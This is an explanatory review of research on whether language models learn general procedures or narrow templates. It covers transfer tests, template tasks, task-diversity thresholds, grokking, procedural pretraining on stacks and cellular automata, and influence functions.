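The easiest evidence to collect is whether a model still solves a problem after its content changes. Researchers only need to send the model new versions of the problem, which they can do even with a commercial model whose weights are secret. If the model fails when only the story changes, that suggests a narrow template, but success can't show whether the model has one procedure for rate problems or several that give the same answers.

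In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters give an extreme case of this problem. They trained 100 small networks to compute 2x + 2. A network could double x and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the result. Both methods give the same answer for every x, so testing a network's answers can't show which method it uses. But the method affects what the network can easily learn next. A network that doubles first can compute 4x + 2 with one change, multiplying by 4 instead of 2. To compute 4x + 4, it must also change the number it adds. A network that adds 1 first can learn 4x + 4 more easily than 4x + 2, because 4x + 4 equals 4(x + 1).

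Morrison and colleagues retrained each network on six such pairs and recorded which member of each pair it learned faster. By this test, 54 networks resembled the method that adds first, 13 resembled the method that doubles first, and 33 didn't clearly resemble either. Comparisons of the networks' activations and weights didn't reliably show the same division. A simple program could read both 2x and x + 1 from every hidden layer, whichever method the network seemed to use. Finding a quantity in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

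Transfer is also ambiguous evidence because it depends on how a network learns as well as on what it has stored. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network by hand that visibly doubled its input first. With ordinary training, the transfer test identified this method correctly. With a training rule that also pulled the weights towards one another, the same starting network learned 4x + 4 faster, so the test wrongly pointed to the other method. A lack of transfer can also mislead. If a model has already mastered a rate procedure, further training on travel problems may not improve the procedure or the model's score on tank problems, even though both kinds of problem use it.

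Intervening on a model's internal states tests causes more directly. A researcher might find the activations that seem to represent speed in a car problem and copy them into a pump problem. If the model then answers as though the pump worked at that rate, it probably uses some of the same computation for both problems. Disabling a component is a cruder test. Disabling one that reads numbers would impair performance on both car and pump problems, so the researcher should also check arithmetic problems that don't involve rates. Another component may also take over from the disabled one and hide its role. Both methods require access to the model's activations.

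| Evidence | Specific templates only | General templates as well | New problem models | Result against general templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers under changed content | Errors increase as the story or format moves away from the training examples | Answers stay correct across subjects and formats while the structure is the same | Answers stay correct even under unfamiliar rules, if the solver has time to work them out | Errors after a change of story alone, even with a hint that names the relation |
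| Transfer from training | Gains on close variants; almost none on distant tasks after controls | Gains on some distant tasks that share a structure, beyond those from scrambled data | Broad gains if training improves the building of models; little gain if the solver could already do it | No more gain than from scrambled data, across many distant tasks chosen in advance that the model had room to improve on |
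| Intervention on internal states | Disabling a part harms one kind of task | Disabling a part harms several kinds that share a structure and spares others | Changing the representation built for one problem changes the later steps of its solution | Separate parts for each subject, even where the same relation applies |

A model could also fit different columns on different tasks.

### How much a result should change the estimate

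We can compare the strength of these results with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have only specific templates or to have general ones as well. They expect near transfer with probability 0.9 if the model has general templates and 0.6 if it doesn't. The 0.6 should be fairly high because specific templates can also cover close variants. Finding near transfer then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability of general templates from 50% to 60%.

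Suppose a well-controlled experiment would find far transfer with probability 0.5 if the model has general templates and 0.05 if it doesn't. The first probability is only 0.5 because a model with some general templates may lack one for the tasks tested. Finding far transfer would then multiply the odds that the model has general templates by ten, raising the probability from 50% to about 91%. Six independent findings of near transfer would have a similar effect, since each multiplies the odds by 1.5 and 1.5⁶ is about 11, but experiments on the same model and similar tasks are rarely independent.

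Most of this strength comes from the controls. If shared format or leaked test problems could easily produce the same result, the probability of seeing it without general templates might be 0.4 instead of 0.05. The odds would then change by a factor of only 1.25, and the probability of general templates would rise to about 56%.

Failing to find transfer is evidence against general templates. With the same numbers, failing to find controlled far transfer lowers the probability from 50% to about 34%, while failing to find near transfer lowers it to 20%. These likelihoods are invented, and people who disagree about general templates may disagree about them too.

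### An early map of transfer in Babbage and Davinci

A small study posted on LessWrong used transfer to group tasks, with two older OpenAI models, Babbage and the larger Davinci. *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (2020) had already measured transfer between language tasks with an earlier model, BERT. The LessWrong researchers picked eight tasks, which they described as "somewhat random". Five were mathematical (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and mixed expressions), and three were multiple-choice questions on faith, science and translation.

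For each pair of tasks, A and B, one study trained a model on 200 examples of A and then on 10 examples of B. It compared this model's score on B with that of a model trained only on the 10 examples of B. It also tested models on B after they had trained on the 200 examples of A but before they had trained on any of B. The model Babbage, for example, answered 27% of multiplication problems correctly after training on addition.

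Transfer was often stronger in one direction than the other. In both models, training on addition helped with subtraction much more than the reverse, and training on translation helped with faith questions, while training on faith questions either had no effect on translation or made it worse. In Davinci, training on expressions that mixed only addition and multiplication greatly improved subtraction. The tasks fell into three groups: mathematics, trivia and translation. The researchers therefore suggested that transfer could be a fairly objective measure of how similar two tasks are, although they expected it to depend on the type of model.

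One commenter suggested taking the geometric mean of the transfer scores in the two directions to get a single similarity score for each pair of tasks. That would discard the difference between the directions, and it wouldn't work when one of the scores is negative. *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (2024) treats a fall in B's score as a sign that two tasks are related but dissimilar, and no change as a sign that they are unrelated.

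Almost any training improved scores on faith questions. In Babbage, training on faith questions improved science scores more than faith scores. These gains seem more likely to come from a general benefit of training or a shared answer format than from a template common to arithmetic and faith, but the study had no scrambled control to check this. Most of its clearest transfer was near transfer, between kinds of arithmetic.

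The researchers' main conclusion was that the ability to generalise grows more slowly with model size than specific abilities do, because training on A helped Babbage with B more than it helped Davinci. A commenter suggested two other reasons why Davinci gained less. It probably did well on many of the tasks already, leaving less room to improve, and larger models often learn more from a few examples, so the 10 examples of B may have been enough without A. The charts are also hard to interpret because the post describes their values as improvements, but one of the researchers described them in a reply as plain scores.

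Sachdeva and colleagues trained three sizes of a Qwen model that handles images and text on 13 visual tasks, such as counting objects and judging depth, and found a different pattern. After they adjusted for room to improve, helpful transfer increased with size, while harmful transfer showed no consistent trend. Visual tasks may well behave differently from arithmetic, but this result makes it harder to draw a general rule about size from the Babbage and Davinci results.

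Another commenter proposed repeating the LessWrong experiment with invented tasks, such as an operation in which "&" means "add three before dividing by the following number". Such an operation could not have appeared in the pretraining data, and the researchers could decide which steps it shared with the training tasks.

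## When does training produce one general rule instead of many specific ones?

Researchers have the most control when they train a small model from scratch on data they generate themselves. They know the correct rule and every example the model has seen. They can change one thing at a time, such as the number of tasks, and see whether the model learns the rule or only those examples.

### Templates with wildcards

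*When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) defines a template as a string in which some positions hold wildcards. Replacing the wildcards with symbols produces an example. Different wildcards get different symbols, and no wildcard gets a symbol that the template already contains. With Greek letters as wildcards, ααβST matches QQRST. It doesn't match QQQST, where α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, where β would be S.

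The simplest task has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. A model might be trained on AA and BB (+1) and on AB and BA (−1), then tested on CC and CD, where C and D are symbols it never saw in training. Memorising the four training strings doesn't help with these, but a model that has learned to compare the two symbols will label CC +1 and CD −1. The same kind of test works with short programs, where a model trained on programs such as "a=1;b=-1;print(a)" is tested on the same programs with new variable names.

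Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn any task of this kind from enough varied examples, provided that there are finitely many templates and no string matches two of them. With n training examples, the error on any matching string is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), where C and c don't depend on n or ρ. The quantity ρ measures the variety of symbols. It is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol fills a wildcard in an example. If αβ draws evenly on 1,000 symbols, each symbol appears in 2 of every 1,000 examples, so ρ is 500. Quadrupling both n and ρ halves the bound, but a million examples made from ten symbols would guarantee very little.

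The proof covers an idealised one-layer transformer of infinite width, in which training adjusts only the final layer and every template ends with the same marker token. Ordinary two-layer transformers also learned the program task, but they needed a very large number of examples for such a simple task. The theorem also covers only new symbols in templates seen in training, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on αα and αβ will handle αβα.

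### Why the network's design matters

Fully connected networks, an older design in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, fail this test however much data they get. Weights that solve the task exist, but gradient descent doesn't find them because the network has separate input weights for each symbol in each position. Training on A and B provides no information about the weights for C and D, which start at random values. The average output for CC over those random starts must therefore equal the average output for CD. The correct answers are +1 and −1, so the expected squared error on at least one of the two strings is 1 or more, which is no better than always answering 0.

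A transformer can succeed because attention multiplies together the vectors for symbols in different positions. These products indicate which positions hold the same symbol. The pattern of matches is the same for AA and CC, and the same for AB and CD, because it doesn't depend on which symbols the string contains.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues made the comparison easier by adding a trainable number, a, to each attention head (the units that carry out attention in parallel). A head normally scores two positions by multiplying their vectors through a learned matrix, W_K W_Qᵀ. They replaced this matrix with W_K W_Qᵀ + aI, where I is the identity matrix, so that a direct match between the vectors adds to the score. With this change, the model needed about a tenth as many examples on several template tasks.

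In a copying task where the template α has the label α, a model that sees D should answer D, even if D was never an answer in training. The researchers prove that early training of a very wide attention-only network doesn't reduce its error on unseen symbols in this task. To help with copying, they add another number, b, and replace W_V W_Oᵀ, the matrix that determines what a head passes on, with W_V W_Oᵀ + bI. This lets the head pass on a symbol's vector unchanged.

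Adding both numbers to every head gave GPT-2 only 288 weights beyond its original 117 million, but lowered its perplexity on one set of Wikipedia articles from 64.0 to 60.5. Ordinary pretraining may produce something similar. A pretrained GPT-2 did better on a template task than one that started from random weights, and some of the pretrained model's heads already had matrices resembling the modified ones.

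### How many tasks a model needs to see

Whereas template tasks vary the symbols, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with an input x of eight numbers and a target y equal to w·x plus random noise, and the transformer predicted each target from the examples before it. All the pretraining data came from a fixed set of M lists drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and the researchers then tested the model on new lists from the same distribution.

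They compared the model with two reference predictors. A memorising predictor assumes that the hidden list is one of the M training lists. It weights each list in proportion to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the list's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, and then averages them. No predictor does better on the training tasks. Ridge regression, the general predictor, ignores the training lists and estimates

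w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs in the prompt and y the targets. It is the best possible predictor for new lists.

Suppose the task is to estimate a single slope, and training included only the slopes 1 and 3. The noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt pairs the input 1 with the target 5. The memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on 3, the slope that fits better, while ridge regression estimates 5/1.25 = 4. After four identical examples, ridge regression estimates 20/4.25, or about 4.7, but the memorising predictor's estimate stays at about 3.

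With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, and with more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by training on more examples of the same tasks. The extra examples made the model more like the memorising predictor when there were fewer than about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, and more like ridge regression when there were more than 2¹⁵ (32,768), even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training error. The model also beat a version of the memorising predictor that blurred each stored list to cover nearby ones, so it was probably doing more than storing imprecise copies of its training tasks.

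The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the lists, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of lists needed to cover the whole space, which grows exponentially with their length. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper raised the threshold. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but worsened performance.

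A large number of tasks may still cover only a narrow range. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied the number of tasks and their spread. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range solved new tasks inside that range but not outside it. They began to succeed outside it when the angle describing the spread reached about 120 degrees. Using longer lists of examples or deeper networks did not change this threshold. Similarly, training on a million school problems about trains might teach a model to solve other train problems but not problems about pumps.

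### Fit, complexity and training time

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why a model would learn a rule that fits its training data less well. They studied regression, classification and a task of estimating the mix of balls in an urn, and treated training as a competition between a memorising predictor and a general one:

log-odds of memorising = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC.

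Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks, and ΔC measures how much more complex that predictor is. The other symbols are constants. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The formula adds a term for training time to the description-length argument.

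Early in training, N is small and the complexity term favours the general rule. If training continues, the advantage in fit can outweigh it, and the model drifts towards memorising. The two terms are equal when

N = (ΔC/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC would make the general phase last four times as long. Training on more tasks also lengthens this phase by shrinking ΔL, because memorising a dense enough set of tasks gives nearly the same answers as using the general rule.

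With three fitted constants, one of them inside ΔC, the formula predicted the models' outputs very closely, accounting for an average of 97% of their variation in regression. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more, which fits the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found in deeper small models. But this account covers only two predictors, and compressed file size is a rough guide to how hard a predictor is to implement in a transformer.

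The two groups also disagree about long training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models slowly drifted towards memorising even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues reported that models above the threshold only came closer to ridge regression. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer a possible reconciliation in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model can memorise the chains, work out which one produced the prompt, and recall its probabilities. It can also use a general rule, which is to count what followed the current state earlier in the prompt.

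Gibson and colleagues disrupted the connections inside the network one at a time and found a separate circuit for each method. The general one used an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what came next. Below a lower threshold for K, the memorising circuit formed first. Above it, the general circuit formed first, but the model could still switch to memorising with enough training. The delay before the switch grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is an upper threshold. They suggest that above K₂ the network can't reliably store and retrieve the chains, so it keeps the general rule indefinitely. If so, both the slow drift and the lasting general rule could occur, at different levels of diversity.

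### Grokking

Training can also produce the two solutions in the opposite order. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small sets of examples generated by simple algorithms. A typical task is modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). A network could get all its training examples right while doing no better than chance on examples it hadn't trained on, then get those right too after much more training. The researchers called this late improvement grokking and found that it took more training with smaller datasets.

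In a LessWrong discussion of whether language models can reason generally, one commenter proposed that reasoning about a topic is the same thing as grokking it. They defined reasoning as applying rules to reach an answer, and grokking as having learned the rules that generate the data. Such rules are general by definition, so a model that always reasons correctly about a problem must have grokked it. Another participant inferred that language models would then reason generally only about small, simple problems that are common in their training data, because grokking takes so much training. They also suggested that grokking might be sufficient for general reasoning but not necessary.

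*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) supports the proposal. It describes transformers trained to combine facts stored in their weights without writing out any steps. For example, a model might work out who employs Anna's mother from one fact saying who her mother is and another saying who employs that woman. The transformers learned to do this robustly only when training continued long after they had fitted their training data, and how well the skill generalised depended on the task.

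Later experiments show that a model can learn a general rule without the delay. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of the division table in arithmetic modulo a prime. For the prime 113, that is 6,328 examples, whose answers take about 43,300 bits to memorise. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per weight, so a model needs about 55,000 weights to store the answers. The smallest models that solved the task had slightly fewer weights than this, so they must have learned something more compact than the list of answers. Somewhat larger models had room to memorise the list but still generalised immediately. Models consistently memorised first and generalised later only beyond a certain size.

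Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the data and learning the rule. They timed memorisation separately by training on random answers, which have no rule to learn. It took about 12 × e^(11.1f) passes through the data, where f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. That is about 37 passes when f is 0.1 and about 3,100 when f is 0.5. A model with plenty of spare capacity therefore memorises quickly and groks later, while one with less learns the rule before it can memorise the data. The model size at which the two times were equal roughly predicted where grokking began. Their formulas also predicted that no model would consistently grok for primes above about 168, and none of the sizes they tried did so at 197 or 199.

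*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) challenges the link between grokking, or late generalisation, and general circuits for combining facts. With enough training examples of single facts and their combinations, a transformer formed a stable general circuit without the long delay, and transferred to new facts as well as a grokked one did. A grokked transformer also didn't necessarily reason through such a circuit. Late generalisation occurs outside reasoning tasks too. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression.

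The proposal can avoid these objections if "grokking" means only that a model has learned the correct rule, whether early or late. But the proposal is then true by definition and no longer implies that general reasoning needs unusually long training.

### From small models to language models

Large language models usually see most of their training text only about once, whereas small models typically grok after many passes through the same examples. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern proposes instead training extremely large networks on small, diverse datasets to reach solutions that generalise as people do. The blogger Sean Goedecke summarises the argument as a claim that current models generalise worse than people because they haven't grokked their core domains. This is speculative, and the examples of immediate generalisation weaken the case that repetition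 is essential. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) also challenges the contrast between large and small models, reporting that a form of grokking occurs in nearly single-pass pretraining, at different times for different parts of the data.

The small experiments show that task diversity, model capacity and training length can determine whether a model learns a general rule. A large language model's enormous capacity makes memorising easier, but training on varied text with little repetition favours general rules. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks or measure their diversity, so nobody can directly measure which side of a diversity threshold a model is on.

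The general rules in these experiments are also narrow. Ridge regression handles any list of eight numbers but can't predict a Markov chain, and a network that has grokked clock arithmetic has learned nothing about other subjects. In a language model, rules like these would count as specific templates. To learn a general template, a model would need training text in which different subjects share a procedure.

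## What in the training data teaches procedures that carry over?

Ordinary text mixes methods with facts, vocabulary and layout, which makes it hard to identify what in it teaches a reusable procedure. For example, Hernandez and colleagues found that training on English helped their models with Python, but shared words could account for part of that help. Other researchers avoid this problem by training models first on procedural data, meaningless sequences that a simple algorithm generates, and then on text.

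One kind of procedural data uses a stack, a memory that works like a pile of plates. A number means "put this on top" and P means "take away whatever is on top". A short example, with the answer after the bar, is

1 2 3 P | 2 1

The instructions are to put 1, 2 and 3 on the pile and then remove the 3, which leaves 2 and 1, reading from the top. Any other symbols would work as well as these numbers.

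A model can't learn English words or facts about the world from such sequences. If it later learns English faster, the benefit must come either from the structure of the sequences or from some general effect that training has on the weights. Leaked test problems can't explain the benefit, because the sequences don't contain any. Elicitation can't explain it either, because the model starts with random weights and has no earlier abilities to bring out.

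### Brackets, stacks and simple tasks

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained tiny transformers first on one type of procedural data and then on a simple task. In the retrieval task, the model reads 30 markers, each followed by a value, then sees one of the markers again and has to give its value. Models without the procedural training got about 11% right, while those trained first on balanced brackets of four kinds, such as ([{}]), got 98% right. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be why training on brackets helps it retrieve information from earlier in a sequence.

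The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for some of the warm-ups. The "Union" data consists of examples of merging two lists and dropping the repeats. Rule 110 is a fixed rule for updating a row of black and white cells.

| Warm-up | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Multiplication | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 42.7 | 82.7 |
| Brackets, 4 kinds | 98.3 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 |
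| Brackets, 16 kinds | 96.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 39.4 | 95.5 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 62.3 | 34.9 | 46.6 | 21.3 |
| Union | 9.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 63.5 | 16.9 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | not tested | 76.9 |
| Best warm-up for each task, shuffled | 10.3 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 48.4 | 69.9 |

The benefits of a warm-up depended on the task, whereas a general improvement to the network would have helped with every task. The four kinds of brackets that worked so well for retrieval halved accuracy on reversed addition, where the digits run backwards so that carrying goes in the same direction as writing. Union data helped only with multiplication. Sixteen kinds of brackets helped with everything except multiplication, so variety within a warm-up may broaden its benefits. But results for eight kinds didn't consistently fall between those for four and sixteen, and some results varied widely between random starts.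 *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also found that particular types of procedural data improve particular abilities.

The last row of the table is a control in which Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each warm-up sequence. With the order destroyed, most or all of the benefit disappeared. They also tested whether a warm-up helps only by giving the weights a convenient scale. They shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their scale, and accuracy fell to about the level of a model with no warm-up on every task except sorting, which kept part of its gain. Forcing attention to concentrate on fewer positions, as it does after a warm-up, didn't reproduce the benefit either.

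Transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers, which process each position separately. To find out which layers held the useful structure, the researchers kept one type after the warm-up and reset the other to random values. When the warm-up consisted of copying sequences, keeping only the attention layers raised retrieval accuracy from 19% to 99%, apparently because the MLP layers had learned something that interfered with retrieval. After the bracket warm-up, keeping only the attention layers gave 12% and keeping only the MLP layers gave 9%, so the 98% accuracy from this warm-up depended on both.

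The researchers also built a network by combining the attention layers of a model that had learned to remove duplicates with the MLP layers of one that had learned Rule 110. After training on each of four tasks, the network averaged 89%, compared with 57% for a model with no warm-up. One of the conditions for a template is that it can combine with other parts, but this network was trained further after it was assembled, which may have taught the parts to work together.

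### Gains on text, code and mathematics

Jiang and colleagues then trained larger models, with about 124 million weights, on web text, computer code or written mathematics problems. The vectors for the warm-up symbols were of no use here, so the researchers replaced them with random ones. About 2 million procedural tokens, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data, were enough to beat standard pretraining in all three domains.

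After a warm-up on procedural data, a model needed only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to predict as well as a model trained on all of it. For web text, 2.1 million procedural tokens replaced about 295 million ordinary ones, or about 140 each. Adding more procedural data often brought no further gain, so these results don't show that it could replace most text. A model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on about ten times as much web text, needed 66% of that text after a warm-up of 82 million tokens, so each procedural token replaced about 26 ordinary ones. That model may have needed less procedural data than it was given.

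Better prediction led to better results on some tests, though most gains were small. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions rose from 37.3% to 38.2%. The small model with a warm-up solved a few simple programming problems, while the one without solved none in 80 attempts at each. The 1.3-billion-weight model's accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones rose from 73.2% to 75.5%. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) rejects in its title one possible explanation for this last gain, that nested symbols give a model a head start on grammar.

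The useful layers differed by domain. Keeping only the attention layers worked best for pure code, and keeping only the MLP layers worked best for natural language. With the MLP layers alone, the model needed just 42% of the web text. Keeping both worked best for data that mixes language with code or mathematics. Jiang and colleagues find the language result puzzling, because other research suggests that MLP layers store facts, and procedural data contains none.

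### Stacks and chained questions

One ability can change without the change showing in a model's average prediction error. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in small language models with 135 million and 360 million weights in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. They trained each model on stack sequences, which made up about 1% of the pretraining tokens, then on educational web pages, and finally on 20,000 questions from one of three question-answering tests.

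The tests score answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "Curie", precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2/3, or about 67 out of 100.

On MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, the stack warm-up raised the smaller model's average from 38.1 to 42.0 points. It added 2.2 points on HotpotQA and 0.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The models with and without a warm-up predicted ordinary text about equally well, and at the larger size the warm-up made prediction slightly worse, so measuring only perplexity would have missed these gains.

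The gains were mainly on chained questions, where one answer is needed to find the next, such as "Who employs Anna's mother?" Performance improved on every type of chained question in all three tests. There was no consistent gain on questions that compare or combine separate facts, such as which of two films came out first.

A more controlled task gave a similar result. The model read a randomly ordered list of links between ten points in a ring, then had to name the point a given number of steps, up to four, from a starting point. Models with a stack warm-up became almost perfect at every distance, while those pretrained only on language still couldn't reliably find the point four steps away.

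Shinnick and colleagues next kept the warm-up's instructions the same but had P remove the oldest item instead of the newest, which turns the stack into a queue. For 1 2 3 P, the answer becomes 2 3. Models with the queue warm-up did worse on the question-answering tests than models with no warm-up at all. In another variant, the memory was still a stack but the answer listed its contents in random order. This kept much of the benefit, so the order of the answer seems to matter less than how the memory works.

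One possible reason is that a queue doesn't require a chain of steps. In the sequence 1 2 3 P 4 P P, where each P removes a number, a model simulating a queue can count three removals and cross out the first three numbers, which leaves 4. With a stack, the last P removes 2 because the earlier removals took 3 and 4, so the model has to track what each step left behind, as it does in a chained question. Shinnick and colleagues didn't study how the warm-up changes the weights, so this explanation is untested.

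Stack training helped less halfway through language pretraining than at the start, and after language pretraining it didn't help at all. The researchers tried three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. With the best one, the model given stack training after language pretraining scored 37.9 on MuSiQue, slightly below the 38.1 of a model with no stack training. The researchers take this as a sign that early stack training gives the model abilities it would otherwise lack. But with the highest learning rate the score fell to 23.6, so late stack training can damage what the model has learned from language. The lower rates may have avoided most of that damage by teaching the model little about stacks. The experiment shows that the order matters in practice, but it doesn't rule out that a trained model could learn the same structure some other way.

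The early benefit lasted through billions of tokens of language training, but these models are very small by current standards. The larger model's results also come from a single pretraining run, and it didn't improve on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Cellular automata

A stack has one fixed set of rules, but Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used procedural data in which the rule changes from one sequence to the next. A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that change state step by step according to their neighbours' states. The rules in this study were small neural networks with random weights, applied to grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states per cell. The model read one grid after another and predicted what came next. Since every sequence had its own rule, the model had to work out that rule from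 the earlier grids.

Random rules are practically unlimited, so training on these sequences should strongly favour learning a general way to infer rules over memorising them, as task diversity did in experiments by Raventós and colleagues.

A warm-up of 164 million automaton tokens lowered the perplexity of a 1.6-billion-weight model on web text from 14.66 to 13.82, on mathematics from 8.11 to 7.70 and on code from 1.92 to 1.84. A 3-billion-weight model trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages ended with 6% lower perplexity with the warm-up than without it, and a model without the warm-up needed 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same perplexity. The automaton warm-up also worked better than a warm-up on ten times as much natural language. Lee and colleagues suggest that early training on text teaches mostly shallow, local patterns, while each automaton requires the model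 to find a rule and keep applying it.

The improvement on reasoning tests was smaller. With 32 attempts per problem, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, which wasn't significantly better than the result after a bracket warm-up. On a programming test, the gain over no warm-up wasn't significant. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts, but didn't improve with one (15.4% to 15.0%). Some of the four-attempt gain could come from more varied guesses.

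The best warm-up depended on the domain. Lee and colleagues measured the complexity of each automaton by how far a standard program could compress its output. Code benefited most from moderately simple automata, and web text from more complex ones. This matches the domains, since code compresses much further than web text.

Resetting the attention layers after the warm-up did the most harm, both for code and for web text. For web text, keeping the MLP layers made results worse, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that MLP layers were the more useful part for natural language. The two groups used different procedural data and different model sizes, and nobody has yet shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

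Lee and colleagues also looked for induction heads, the look-back mechanism in Gibson and colleagues' general circuit. The warm-up produced 22 times as many of these heads as random weights did. This suggests that the procedure that carries over may be as simple as looking back for a match. But language training also produces induction heads, so the comparison with random weights doesn't show that automata teach anything a model couldn't learn from text.

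### How general the learned structure is

Whatever a model learns from the stack transfers across very different subjects and wording, since meaningless numbers have nothing to do with a question about someone's mother. But the transfer is narrow in structure. It helps with chains but not with comparisons, and removing the oldest item instead of the newest eliminates the benefit.

So a model can apply what it learns across very different subjects and still use it only for problems with one type of structure. This fits neither the view that each skill belongs to one topic nor the view that a single general ability improves everything. If ordinary pretraining works similarly, a model would become more broadly capable by learning many such structures, each useful in many subjects. It would still be accumulating patterns, but how many it needed would depend on the number of structures rather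 than the number of tasks.

The warm-up may also teach less than a finished template. The models in these experiments could answer questions only after training on text and usually on the same kind of question as the test. The warm-up might leave them with a working procedure for following chains, or only with weights from which such a procedure is easier to learn. Either would produce faster learning and higher scores. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to show that the part of the network that handles stacks later handles questions.

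Researchers chose these sequences, unlike ordinary text, for their structure, but there is some evidence that ordinary text teaches similar things. Lee and colleagues found that, during training, automata improved the prediction of text and text improved the prediction of automata.

### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can study what models learn from ordinary pretraining data by taking a trained model's answers and looking for the documents that influenced them. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

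The most direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see whether its answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the model as it stands:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its prediction error on the document, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The gradient ∇L gives the change in error with each weight, so training on the document moves the weights in the direction −∇L. The gradient ∇f shows which weight changes make the answer more likely. H measures how sharply the error on all the training data rises when the weights move, so H⁻¹ shrinks the document's effect most where changing the weights would sharply raise that error.

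Suppose a model had a single weight. Raising it by one unit lowers the document's error by 2 and raises the answer's log-probability by 3, so ∇L is −2. If H is 4, the influence is −3 × (1/4) × (−2) = 1.5. If H were 8, the influence would be 0.75.

H is far too large to compute for real models, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it by treating the layers as independent and counting only the MLP weights. To check their scores, they removed high-scoring examples from a smaller set of fine-tuning data and trained again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

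They then scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. One factual question asked for the world's tallest mountain and its height. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line between two points for both.

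Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the 500 most influential training documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared in those documents 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, the models also relied less on any one document for reasoning questions than for factual ones.

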